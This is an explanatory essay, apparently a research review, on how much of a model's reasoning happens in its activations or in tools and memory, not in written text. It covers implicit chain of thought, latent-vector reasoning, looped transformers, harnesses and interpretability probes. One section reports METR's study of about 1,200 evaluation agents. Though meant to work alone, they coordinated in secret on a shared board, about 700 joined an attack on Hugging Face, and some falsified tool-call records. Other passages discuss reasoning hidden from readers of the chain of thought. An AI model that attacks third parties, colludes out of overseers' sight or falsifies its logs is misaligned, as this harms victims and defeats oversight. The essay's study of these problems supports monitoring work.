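Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's base models improved little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. GPT-4.5 was an exception in the earlier period, with a perplexity similar to that of GPT-5.5. It was also the best model on Hagendorff and Fabi's benchmark, as one would expect if the base model matters most, though this is only a rough check. If it does, much of the growth in OpenAI models'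 no-CoT capability should be recent.

Mowshowitz also reports reasons to be cautious about the curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which can change the measured values. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the curve's shape may be an artefact of measurement. The effects of architecture are also hard to separate from those of prediction, because a change that gives a network more computation per token will often also improve its predictions.

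### Training that removes the written steps

Bai and colleagues' small network multiplied four-digit numbers without written working because its training had removed the working in stages. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced this method. At each stage, the experimenters delete a few more tokens from the start of the working, so the network has to work out only a little more in its activations than before. The 12-layer GPT-2 Small learned this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy, while ordinary training on questions and answers failed beyond four digits.

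This training makes better use of the network's existing layers but doesn't add any, so the network still needs written steps to track a long enough list of cup shuffles. But the training does let it do more reasoning without writing, so two networks with the same architecture can differ greatly in how much they need to write.

### Filler tokens and memory blocks

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or numbers before the answer, add no serial depth, but the network can use the extra positions to work on different parts of a problem at the same time. Suppose the question is whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. At each dot, the network could check some of the pairs for a third number that brings the sum to zero. None of these checks depends on another's result, and at the last position the network would only have to combine them to see whether any had succeeded.

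Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested networks on a problem of this kind in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). The networks solved it when they wrote dots before answering, but not when they had to answer at once. Learning to use the dots was difficult and required training on examples with written steps that could run in parallel. Examples in which each step depended on the one before did not teach the networks to use the dots.

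Current large models seem to have picked up some of this ability from general training. When Greenblatt had Gemini 3 Pro count from 1 to 300 before answering, its accuracy rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. The scores he reports for it include this help. Repeating the question several times worked about as well. These gains are surprising because finding Tesla's age and then the element is a serial task. With more positions, the network may have more chances to retrieve the first fact in an early layer, which leaves enough layers to find the next one. The base model of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained little from counting to 3,000, so the ability to use filler has to be measured for each model.

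A fixed memory block works similarly. Designers add a set number of trained vectors to the input, and the network can use those positions to store and combine information from layer to layer. The block adds room for parallel work and lets many positions share a result. As with the cache, though, only layers above the one that stored the information can use it, unless the software feeds the block back into the first layer on the next pass.

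### Thoughts fed back as vectors

Coconut and CODI feed the activations of a model's last layer back in as its next input. Normally, a model uses these activations to choose a token, and that token's vector becomes the next input. Both methods skip this choice, so the activations are not reduced to a single word. Coconut feeds them back directly, while CODI first passes them through a small additional network. Both use special tokens to mark where the vectors start and end, after which the model writes its answer as ordinary text. Like a written token, each vector adds another pass through all the layers.

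As Dilgren and Wiegreffe explain, both methods use written reasoning as a teacher. Coconut begins with a model that writes its steps and replaces them with vectors one at a time. CODI trains written and vector reasoning together, and pushes the activations at one key token to match in both. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained or obtained models of each kind for arithmetic word problems with one to eight steps, using two small networks as the starting point. Their accuracies were:

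| Method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Written steps | 41.6% | 59.4% |
| Coconut | 33.1% | 35.7% |
| CODI | 42.2% | 56.0% |

CODI came close to the accuracy of written reasoning with fewer than half as many tokens. But the models in the first row never saw any reasoning steps in training. Researchers also trained a single CODI model, based on Llama 3.2 1B, to answer in any of the three ways. On GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems, it scored 36.7% when answering immediately, 41.6% with vectors and 42.1% with written steps. The vectors still helped, but only by about 5 percentage points. On MultiArith, an easier arithmetic set, they raised the score more, from 67.8% to 83.3%.

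So far, these models have not gained a clear advantage from reasoning in vectors instead of words, even though a vector can hold more information. They are tiny by current standards and may not have learned to use the extra capacity. Written steps also have an advantage in training, because people can supply examples of good ones.

### Layers that repeat

A network can also gain serial depth by running some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Researchers call this a looped transformer, or recurrent depth. If *a* layers come before the loop, *b* layers are inside it and *c* layers come after it, then *r* rounds give a depth of

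a + rb + c

layers, while the network needs to store only a + b + c. Understanding AI, a newsletter, gives the example of 100 layers that run twice. Such a network might reason nearly as well as one with 200 separate layers while taking up less memory.

The loop runs for every token, whereas Coconut's vectors come in a block before the answer. A looped model can therefore still write a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of 2018. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) traces how it reached recent models. Wallstreetcn's Chinese translation of the article, *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, lists ByteDance's Ouro and the open model Nanbeige4.2-3B among the examples.

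Most public information about the loop in OpenAI's own model comes from the press. According to Wallstreetcn, The Information reported two days before GPT-6 Astra's release, citing inside sources, that the model used recurrent depth and that this could make some or all of its reasoning invisible. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied publicly that the depth of computation in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Understanding AI describes the model as running its layers twice, or possibly more, for each token, so the exact design remains unclear.

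Pachocki's figure limits the change, but the change could still matter. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction for finding paths, going from 32 layers to 64 raises the largest solvable graph from 64 points to about four million. A trained model probably won't gain that much, and a model that can run only twice as many operations in a row as GPT-4 still has to write during any long serial computation. Astra does write a chain of thought on harder problems.

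Understanding AI cites an independent test, without saying who ran it, in which Astra had "8.6x better odds" of doing a reasoning task without a chain of thought than Claude Fable 5.1, the next best model. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If Fable solved half of the tasks, Astra would solve about 90%. If Fable solved 10%, Astra would solve about 49%. Either would be a large improvement, though less dramatic than the multiplier sounds.

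People disagree about how much the loop contributes to this. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that the model's chain of thought had become less informative because the model was more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes". Raschka also doubts that the loop explains Astra's shorter chains of thought. He thinks that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need to write out less of their reasoning. He notes that in OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 family, Luna used 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, and nobody concluded that Sol was harder to interpret.

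Raschka is right that a short chain of thought doesn't prove that a model has done the missing steps internally, since the model may have left out only detours. Tests without a chain of thought are therefore better evidence than its length, and Pachocki and colleagues report that some architectural changes do help in those tests. The earlier remark by Korbak, who co-wrote that study, could still be correct if most of Astra's improvement came from its better base model and the loop added a smaller part. Settling this would require comparing two models with the same training and similar perplexity, only one of which has the loop.

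### Reading steps that were never written

Someone who reads the page can't see the reasoning inside the activations, but researchers can recover some of it. Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried this with Coconut and CODI on the arithmetic problems, where the models needed at least some of their vectors. They put each vector through the operation that a model normally uses to choose a word, and kept the ten highest-scoring tokens.

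In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 to finish a sudoku, and the task is to work out how long 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus will take her. In a Coconut model based on GPT-2 Small, the first vector's top tokens included 3 and 10, and the next vector's included 30. Later vectors gave 5 and 8, then 40, and finally 70. Someone who expects the steps 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70 can find them all in order.

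Dilgren and Wiegreffe automated this search. Their program works backwards from the final answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appear at earlier positions than that step's result. When the models answered correctly, the search found a complete expected solution in up to 65–93% of cases. It found one less often when they answered incorrectly. Since ten tokens per vector allow many accidental matches, the researchers also ran the search on solutions to other problems with the same number of steps.

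The search requires knowing in advance what to look for. Most problems in the set came with several acceptable solutions, with a median of five, and finding any one counted as a success. A model that used an unexpected method would look unreadable even if its activations contained many meaningful numbers. A match, like a probe result, also can't show that the model used the numbers.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe got around the first difficulty with a method that needs no solution in advance. It proposes steps that a vector might encode, changes the question and checks whether the vector's top tokens change to match. In the Carmen example, if the question asks about 4 crosswords instead, the 30 should become 40. The method found a solution that passed these checks for most of the correct answers but only a minority of the wrong ones.

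Activation patching addresses the other difficulty. The researchers who trained the CODI model with three ways of answering gave it 1,000 problems. In one, a team starts with 3 members, recruits 5 more, and then has each member recruit 2. The answer is 24, and the intermediate values are 8 and 16. The model's third vector strongly encoded the 8 and its fifth the 16. Accuracy fell when the researchers overwrote these vectors with averages from problems that had different intermediate values, but not when the averages came from unrelated problems with the same values. Overwriting the fifth vector with an average from problems with a different value also sometimes changed the answer to the one that value implied, much more often than overwriting it with a random vector did.

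The model seems to have worked out part of the answer from the question itself and kept another part in the vectors. When the researchers blurred the numbers in the question so that the model could no longer compute from them, it almost never answered correctly. Restoring the vectors brought accuracy back to about 20%, compared with 55% normally. The correct intermediate values were also strongly present in the vectors on many problems the model got wrong, so an observer could read sensible steps and still be misled about the answer.

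These results are encouraging, but they come from arithmetic tasks and models with about a billion weights or fewer. They are probably due in part to how the models were trained. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, and their vectors come from the last layer, whose activations a model normally turns into words. A looped network passes activations between middle layers. These activations need not correspond to words, and looping doesn't require the network to imitate written steps. A model that learned to reason in vectors only from rewards for correct answers might develop its own way of encoding the steps. Researchers might need other tools to read those steps, and they would have no written version to compare them with.

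## Memory files, tools and stores shared by several agents

Tools, files and databases move some of the reasoning outside the network, whereas extra loops and vectors keep more of it inside. The network can use what is outside only after the harness copies it into the context.

### A hash computed by an interpreter

SHA-256 is a standard function that turns any text into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. If a user asks for the hash of "343 times 822", a model with a Python interpreter can write one line:

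`hashlib.sha256(b"343 times 822").hexdigest()`

The harness sends this line to the interpreter and adds the 64-character output to the context. The model then copies the output into its answer.

To compute those characters, the interpreter updates eight 32-bit numbers by mixing them with the text over 64 rounds. Each round needs the results of the previous one, and nobody knows a way to skip any. Changing one letter of the text changes about half of the output bits on average, so an estimate is useless. The values between rounds exist only in the interpreter's memory. Probing the network's activations for the state after round 30 should find nothing, because that state never enters the context and computing it in one pass would take far more serial steps than the network has layers.

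When a network calls a tool to compute a SHA-256 hash, it has to represent the request (the text and the function to apply to it) and later the result, but not the procedure. Its weights may well contain knowledge of SHA-256, since many models can write out the algorithm, but the call doesn't use that knowledge and would work just as well for a function absent from the training data. The hash of "abc", which starts with ba7816bf, could be an exception because it appears in so much documentation that a model might recall it without running anything.

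Claims about what language models can do often fail to distinguish a model from a model equipped with tools, as Trott complains in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. Someone who builds a mathematics tutor needs to know whether the reliable arithmetic came from a model alone or from a model with a calculator. Trott quotes the linguist Tal Linzen, who thinks that a language model combined with a Python interpreter should no longer be called a language model.

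A model can also write the tool it uses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, a nonprofit that publishes puzzle benchmarks, describes Astra playing unfamiliar computer games with a sandbox where it could run its own code. For a maze-like game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. The procedure did pass through the network this time, at least piece by piece, because the model wrote every line. The interpreter still ran the code, and the model received only the printed output.

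### Facts and plans that arrive from a file

With retrieval, the model sends a query. In a common design, software has already split a collection of documents into passages and computed a vector for each. It then computes a vector for the query and copies the passages with the closest vectors into the context.

Suppose a city gave one of its bus routes to a new company after the model's training had ended. The weights can't contain the company's name. While the model writes its query, the activations may represent the route and the user's question about who runs it, but not the answer. Once the harness loads the right passage, the model can read the name on its next pass.

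The search software also does part of the reasoning, because it selects what is relevant. If the harness loads the ten top-ranked passages and the one the network needs ranks eleventh, the network has to answer without it, and nothing in the context shows that it is missing.

A memory file can preserve a plan between sessions. A model might write an eight-step plan to a file and finish two steps before its session ends. The activations that represented the plan are then gone and the weights haven't changed, so the plan exists only in the file until someone starts a new session. If the harness then loads only the third step, the network can carry it out without representing the other seven. If someone edited the file in the meantime, the model would follow the altered plan, just as Otto would go to the wrong street if someone changed the address in his notebook.

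It is hard to say how much of such a store belongs to the system. Trott suggests deciding this separately for each operation. When a model answers a question by searching the web, the system would include the model, its calls to the search engine and the pages it opened, but not the rest of the internet. This works well for explaining a single answer, but when explaining a mistake, the passage ranked eleventh, which the harness didn't load, may matter as much as the ten it did.

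### Erasing the working and keeping the results

Researchers trained networks to use a separate memory before large language models existed. In 2014 Alex Graves, Greg Wayne and Ivo Danihelka of Google DeepMind introduced neural Turing machines, in which a network reads from and writes to a grid of numbers. Each read returns a weighted average of all the rows, and each write changes every row a little. Because these operations are smooth, ordinary training could adjust how the network used its memory. The network learned simple procedures, such as copying and sorting, from examples.

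Language models more often read and write single entries as text. Sung, Hartmann and Zhou (2026), in *Reasoning with Context Management and External Memory*, added a memory of this kind to PENCIL, an earlier method that erases finished reasoning to save space. A PENCIL model uses three special tokens to mark where a piece of working starts, where its result starts and where the result ends. With brackets and a bar in place of those tokens, the rule is

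C ⟨ T | A ⟩ → C A

where C is the earlier text, T the working and A the result. When the model writes the closing token, software deletes T. The context stays short, but if the same subproblem comes up again, the model has to solve it again.

The new method, RCMEM, lets the model save a result first. The model writes a label and a value between two write tokens, and software stores the value under that label. To get it back, the model writes the label between two read tokens. Software inserts the stored value, and the erasing rule then removes the request but leaves the value.

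Sung and colleagues tested this mainly on the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Let P(n, w) be the best value obtainable from the first n items with capacity w. If item n fits, the choice is whether to take it:

P(n, w) = max( P(n − 1, w), P(n − 1, w − weightₙ) + valueₙ )

If the capacity is 12 and the last three items weigh 3, 2 and 1, then taking the 2 and the 1 leaves a capacity of 9 for the other items, and so does taking only the 3. Both branches need the same value, P(n − 3, 9). A model without a memory computes it twice, and this kind of repetition can make the work grow exponentially with the number of items. With a memory, the work grows only in proportion to the number of items times the capacity.

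The experimenters trained small networks from scratch on program-generated solutions that already had the reads and writes in the right places. In a network of 3.17 million weights, the memory made almost no difference up to seven items. At eight, accuracy was 95.6% with the memory and 92.6% without it. A network that never erased anything got 5.6%, probably because its written steps no longer fitted in its 512-token context. By ten items, the model with the memory also took about half as long to answer.

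To check that the stored values mattered, Sung and colleagues trained a network on the same solutions but disconnected the memory, so it had to predict each value it would otherwise have read. At four items, it did almost as well as the network with the memory. At ten, it scored 63.8%, compared with 91.8% for the network with the memory, which had supplied values that the network couldn't reliably produce itself. But this comparison makes the benefit over plain PENCIL look larger than it is, because the disconnected network had never learned to redo the subproblems. At eight items, it scored 79.4%, while plain PENCIL, which had learned to redo them, scored 92.6%.

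A memory saves work only when the same result is needed more than once. On a second task, finding the longest sequence of letters that two strings have in common, networks reached 100% accuracy with or without the memory, but they needed fewer training examples with it. On the third task, finding shortest paths with a method that already avoids repeated work, the memory roughly tripled the running time and did not consistently improve accuracy.

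The results also depended heavily on how the software handled mistakes. The smallest network, with 0.4 million weights, sometimes tried to read values it had never stored. On six-item knapsack problems, it scored 58.4% without a memory and only 28.4% with one. When the software deleted invalid reads and let the network compute the values instead, the network scored about 70%.

PENCIL, like Schuurmans's machine, can already carry out any computation in principle, so Sung and colleagues don't claim that the memory lets a model solve new kinds of problem. They also report that their networks had difficulty learning when to use the memory from token prediction alone. Their training solutions had the right moments marked, but nobody can mark them in advance for most open-ended work.

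### Partial solutions in a database

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses language models to improve programs. A person supplies a starting program, some instructions and an evaluator. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluator as ordinary code that runs a program and scores it. In each round, the harness picks programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, and the model writes a modified version. The evaluator scores the new program, and the harness stores it with its score.

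When the database is full, software ranks the programs by score or diversity and deletes some, according to *ThetaEvolve* (2025). The software has to preserve some variety, or the database would fill with near copies of the current best program. It can do this by letting several groups of programs evolve separately, or by keeping good programs that differ in features such as length and complexity, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026).

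Each call to the model may include one or more complete programs, so a network could represent a whole winning program while editing it. But no call includes the whole database, and the software decides which programs to develop further. The search is therefore spread over many calls, a scoring program and a selection rule. In the mathematical work, the evolved programs were often search methods that looked for a geometric or numerical construction when the evaluator ran them, so another part of the search took place outside the network.

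In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) recorded 121 runs of 100 rounds each, using four evolutionary coding systems that did not include AlphaEvolve. They traced the best program in each run back through its ancestors to the starting program. The median chain was only six steps long on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. Most rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result.

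About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the same run. This could happen because the database keeps good programs, but the prompt for a new call doesn't show what earlier calls tried and rejected. The models may also tend to write the same line whenever they are given a similar program.

The evaluator can also misdirect the search. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on hidden tests, they found that two of the four systems had overfitted to the visible tests on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, the hidden-test rating rose by 1,606 points with one system and fell by 1,610 with another, although both systems had improved the visible score. A model's edit could be a sensible response to the scores it received and still make the program worse.

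### What a harness keeps between moves

In September 2026, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal, and they score higher if they use fewer actions. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize doesn't give models code execution or web search by default, so the adapter's advantage didn't come from tools like Astra's maze solver.

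The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to write. Astra often wrote its notes in a short code, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's private reasoning from earlier requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. If the conversation grows too long, OpenAI's software compacts it.

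OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that the official harness then discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to make sense of the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

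Comparing 62.7% with 99.9% mixes two settings for how much the model reasons before each action, because the first score comes from the maximum setting and the second from the high one. ARC Prize also published the scores for matching settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
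| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The network is the same in both columns and the adapter adds no information about the games, so almost all of the difference must come from how the harness handles Astra's earlier work. ARC Prize runs each test once, and the Standard score was twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning, which suggests that single scores can be quite noisy. But noise can't plausibly explain gaps this large in every row.

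These figures still don't measure how much memory as a whole improves scores. The Standard harness also keeps state, as notes, and ARC Prize didn't report a run without them. The adapter combines retained reasoning with compaction, and neither ARC Prize nor OpenAI gives separate scores for the two. The last row is hard to explain if retained reasoning is the main cause. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to none scored 34 points more on the adapter than it did with maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. If that setting switches off private reasoning, there would have been little to retain, and most of the gain in that row must have come from compaction or some other feature of the adapter.

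Better storage was also not enough for a weaker network. When OpenAI tested its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol with both settings on the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Sol had scored 7.8% on the Standard harness, far below Astra's 62.7%, so much of Astra's success comes from the network, and the headline "the harness, not the model" overstates the harness's role. But by discarding information, a harness can evidently lower even a strong network's result by a third of the possible score or more.

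### A message board with 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with thousands of agents, each of which should have worked alone. About 1,200 of them found a place where they could all write, and used it as a message board. About 700 later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how they worked together. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

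Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 37,000 messages shared information or ideas, and about 19,000 asked questions or made requests. The board stored posts but did no computation, so a post affected another agent only if that agent read it. By the second day, the list of top-level messages alone was 14 megabytes, far more than a model can usually fit into its context, so agents had to work from a small part of the record.

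Some agents specialised in coordination. One that METR calls PHASEONE[big] sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents took these on and passed parts of them to others. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. The agents also developed rules for shared resources. An "owner" was responsible for a resource, a "hold" was a request that others not touch it, and a "veto" blocked a proposal. These rules sometimes failed. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto, and went ahead when nobody replied.

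The board let agents draw conclusions from events they hadn't observed. Early on, one agent reported that its environment had crashed and restarted. Another suggested that a lack of memory caused such restarts, but this explanation lost support after more agents reported restarts when little memory was in use. A restart set an agent back to an earlier point in its history, while its messages stayed on the board, so agents seem to have begun saving copies of their notes there. The board also spread mistakes. One agent predicted a wave of restarts from a pattern it thought it had seen and persuaded others to speed up their plans, but no restarts came at that time.

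Some experiments produced results only after the agent that ran them had finished, so these agents set up scripts to post the results to the board. The results could never enter the activations of the agent that had designed the experiment, but other agents read them on the board and used them to plan their next attempts.

METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, and could match almost any message to its writer. Some ideas can therefore be traced from one agent to the next. On 9 July, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too crowded and wrote that it might introduce a new convention. METR believes this agent came up with mailboxes independently. Later, another agent looked at an existing mailbox, wrote that it would use "this new convention", and made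 its own, so it quite clearly got the idea from the board.

For most decisions, the record is less clear. About 95% of the agents ran the same model, so two of them could have the same idea without any contact, as the first two mailbox makers apparently did. Many agents doing the same thing is therefore weak evidence that the board caused it. A better test would be to rerun an agent with one message removed, but METR couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. METR also had no activations, and a transcript can show that an agent read a message and then wrote down a reason to act, but not whether the network was already inclined to act before writing it.

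The same problem affects METR's figures on motives, which count reasons that the agents wrote down. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in learning how their work would be scored, and 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also the model behind about 5% of the agents, classified the reasons, and METR had no time to check the classifications in detail. The transcripts also had gaps, and in about 7% of them agents had falsified some recorded tool calls. METR thinks the group achieved things that even a very long-lived single agent probably couldn't have, but says it is hard to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

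One of the better documented decisions concerned a shared file that had disappeared. Its owner, an agent METR calls B, didn't respond. Another agent, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. D found out how long a different agent had once waited in a similar situation, announced its own countdown, and uploaded its copy after receiving no veto. B later returned and thanked it. The precedent and the rule came from the group, and D wrote out its reasons for applying them. Only a rerun could show whether D would have waited at all without the precedent.

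## What internal activations show and what they miss

Unlike METR, researchers who study open models or their own company's models can record the text and the activations together. They have found several things in the activations that a reader of the text would probably miss.

### Which sentences a solution needs

In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin and colleagues looked for the sentences in a written solution that a model can't do without. They used five open models with 1.5 to 20 billion weights, and kept only maths problems that a model solved with written steps and usually failed without them. They cut each solution off at the first point where the model could give the right answer, then tried deleting the sentences before that point one by one. They kept a deletion if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts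 and was still fairly likely to write the shortened text. The second condition excludes solutions that just state the answer.

The order of deletion matters because deleting one sentence may make another necessary. An order based on gradients, which measure how strongly each sentence influences the probability of later ones, left 18% to 31% of the sentences. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the sentences from the text alone, 31% to 43% remained. A random order left 22% to 33%. For every model and problem set, the random order left fewer sentences than Gemini's order and at most 4 percentage points more than the gradient order, so most of the shortening seems to have come from testing each deletion.

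The researchers then used the gradient results to label sentences as needed or removable, and trained probes to predict the label from a sentence's activations. The probes were right at least 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Gemini, reading the same sentences in context, was right at most 60% of the time. Because activations at a sentence depend only on that sentence and the text before it, the probes could identify an important step before the model had written any of the later steps that relied on it.

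This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on labelled examples, while Gemini was given only instructions. A small text classifier trained on the same labels did better than Gemini, though worse than the probes. A network can also compute from the text anything that the activations contain about a sentence's importance. When Nikankin and colleagues ran one model's solutions through a different model, probes on the second model's activations did about as well. So a network can compute a sentence's importance as it reads, even if another model wrote the sentence, and a probe can detect that importance more easily from the activations than Gemini could from the words.

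The probes were nonlinear and read every layer at once, so they may have done some of the inference themselves. Nobody changed the information the probes found to see whether the model's later steps changed, so it's unclear whether the model uses it.

### Words that change their meaning as the model writes

*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tracked the activations for particular words over thousands of tokens. It used BlocksWorld, a puzzle in which a player rearranges blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them. A disguised version keeps the rules but replaces the usual words with unrelated ones, so that "attack" might mean pick up and "craves" might mean is on top of. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion weights, solved 96% of the ordinary puzzles but only about a third of the disguised ones. It wrote about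 16,000 tokens on average for the disguised puzzles, compared with 3,600 for the ordinary ones.

The researchers disguised 300 puzzles with 15 different sets of words. Every 200 tokens, they averaged the activations wherever the model had recently written an action's name, then subtracted the average over all the actions. This left a vector for what distinguishes that action from the others. If the model was learning what the words meant in the puzzle, its vector for "attack", which meant "pick up" in one version, should have become more like its vector for the word that meant "pick up" in another. These vectors did become more similar until about 7,000 tokens into a solution, roughly when the model stopped examining single actions and began to combine them. Meanwhile, the vectors for different actions moved apart.

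To test whether these vectors help the model, the researchers took them from late in successful solutions and mixed them into the activations early in other solutions:

new activations = ⅔ h + ⅓ v, rescaled to the length of h

Here h is the original activation vector and v the refined vector for that action. Accuracy rose from 33% to 43% in the best case, though the average gain was smaller. Random vectors also raised accuracy when added in the first ten layers, perhaps because they weakened the words' ordinary meanings. From layer 20 onwards, the refined vectors helped more than random ones, which is better evidence that the model can use the information they contain.

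Kharlapenko and colleagues also gave QwQ's solutions to the base model that QwQ was trained from, and the base model developed similar vectors only slightly more slowly. The improvement therefore requires thousands of tokens of suitable text, but not QwQ's special training. QwQ's training matters because it lets the model write that text for itself, which the base model can't do. The shared meanings appeared as the text accumulated, so a study that measured only the first 2,000 tokens would have found little sign of them.

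The model also keeps track of the actions outside these vectors. It stayed reasonably accurate even when the experimenters replaced every action's vector with the same one for part of the solution, presumably because it could recover the differences between actions from the surrounding text. The study covers only one model and one type of puzzle.

### Supplying part of the solution

If written steps take over work that a network would otherwise do in its activations, then giving the network those steps should leave it with less to do. Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, tested this with a measure of how much the activations change from one token to the next:

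score = average over tokens t of Σ w(t, l) · |h(t, l) − h(t − 1, l)|, summed over layers l

In this formula, h(t, l) is the activation vector at token t in layer l, and the bars stand for the distance between two vectors. The weights w add up to 1 at each token and are largest for the layers that change the activations most. Reasoning models tended to have higher scores on this measure when they answered maths problems correctly, but it was not much better than counting tokens at telling right answers from wrong ones. For Qwen3-4B on 500 competition problems, the measure reached 0.69 and solution length reached 0.71, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

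The researchers then gave Qwen3-4B maths problems along with half of another model's working, all of it, or all of it and the answer. As they supplied more, the model became more accurate and wrote less. The average score fell when they supplied half of the working but returned almost to its original level when they supplied all of it. But the average kept falling within both the correct and the incorrect answers. Furuya and Tanimura conclude that the supplied text replaced internal computation, and that the overall average recovered only because more of the answers were correct.

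The average score within each group could also fall because help moves answers from the wrong group to the right one. Suppose that three wrong answers have scores of 2, 4 and 6, and two right answers have scores of 8 and 10. The averages are 4 and 9. If help turns the answer that scored 6 from wrong to right and every score stays the same, the averages fall to 3 and 8, while the overall average stays at 6. This closely matches what Furuya and Tanimura found with the full working. Comparing each problem's score with and without help would show whether the scores themselves had fallen. The drop in the overall average with half of the working is better evidence, since moving answers between groups can't produce it. However, the score measures movement in the activations, which is only an indirect measure of reasoning.

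### What Claude represents without writing it

An experiment on Anthropic's Claude models tested the same idea by interfering with the activations. It used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates activations into words that the model is in a position to say. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced this method.

For each layer, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations h(t) at one token affects the top layer at that token and at later ones. They averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

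J = average of ∂h_top(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying an activation vector by J and then applying the network's usual last step gives a score to every word in the network's vocabulary. J is an average over many contexts, so a high score means the activations would generally make the network more likely to output that word at some point, even if its next word is a different one.

Given the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activations with the "ant" part, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step worked at earlier layers than swapping the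 answer. This suggests that the model represents the spider first and uses it to find the number of legs, and that the swap doesn't work just because the "spider" vector already contains some of "8".

A model can also reason about one thing while it writes about another. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through writing "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, at higher layers, "seven", though the written text contained no sign of the arithmetic.

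The paper compares these representations to a global workspace, a term from a neuroscience theory in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. The name can mislead, because this workspace consists of activations, whereas a scratchpad or a file is outside the network. In one experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token, excluding those for words the model was about to write. Accuracy on two-hop reasoning dropped sharply, and it fell to nearly zero with the most extensive removal. On the GSM8K maths problems, the removal did much less harm when the model wrote out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

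The researchers infer that the model writes down what it would otherwise have to hold in its activations. Their evidence is stronger than the falling scores in Furuya and Tanimura's study, because the researchers damaged a specific part of the activations and measured the effect. The written steps could also have helped by giving the model more chances to notice and correct its mistakes, so the result doesn't show exactly how much of the reasoning moved into the text.

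### A horse that answered arithmetic questions

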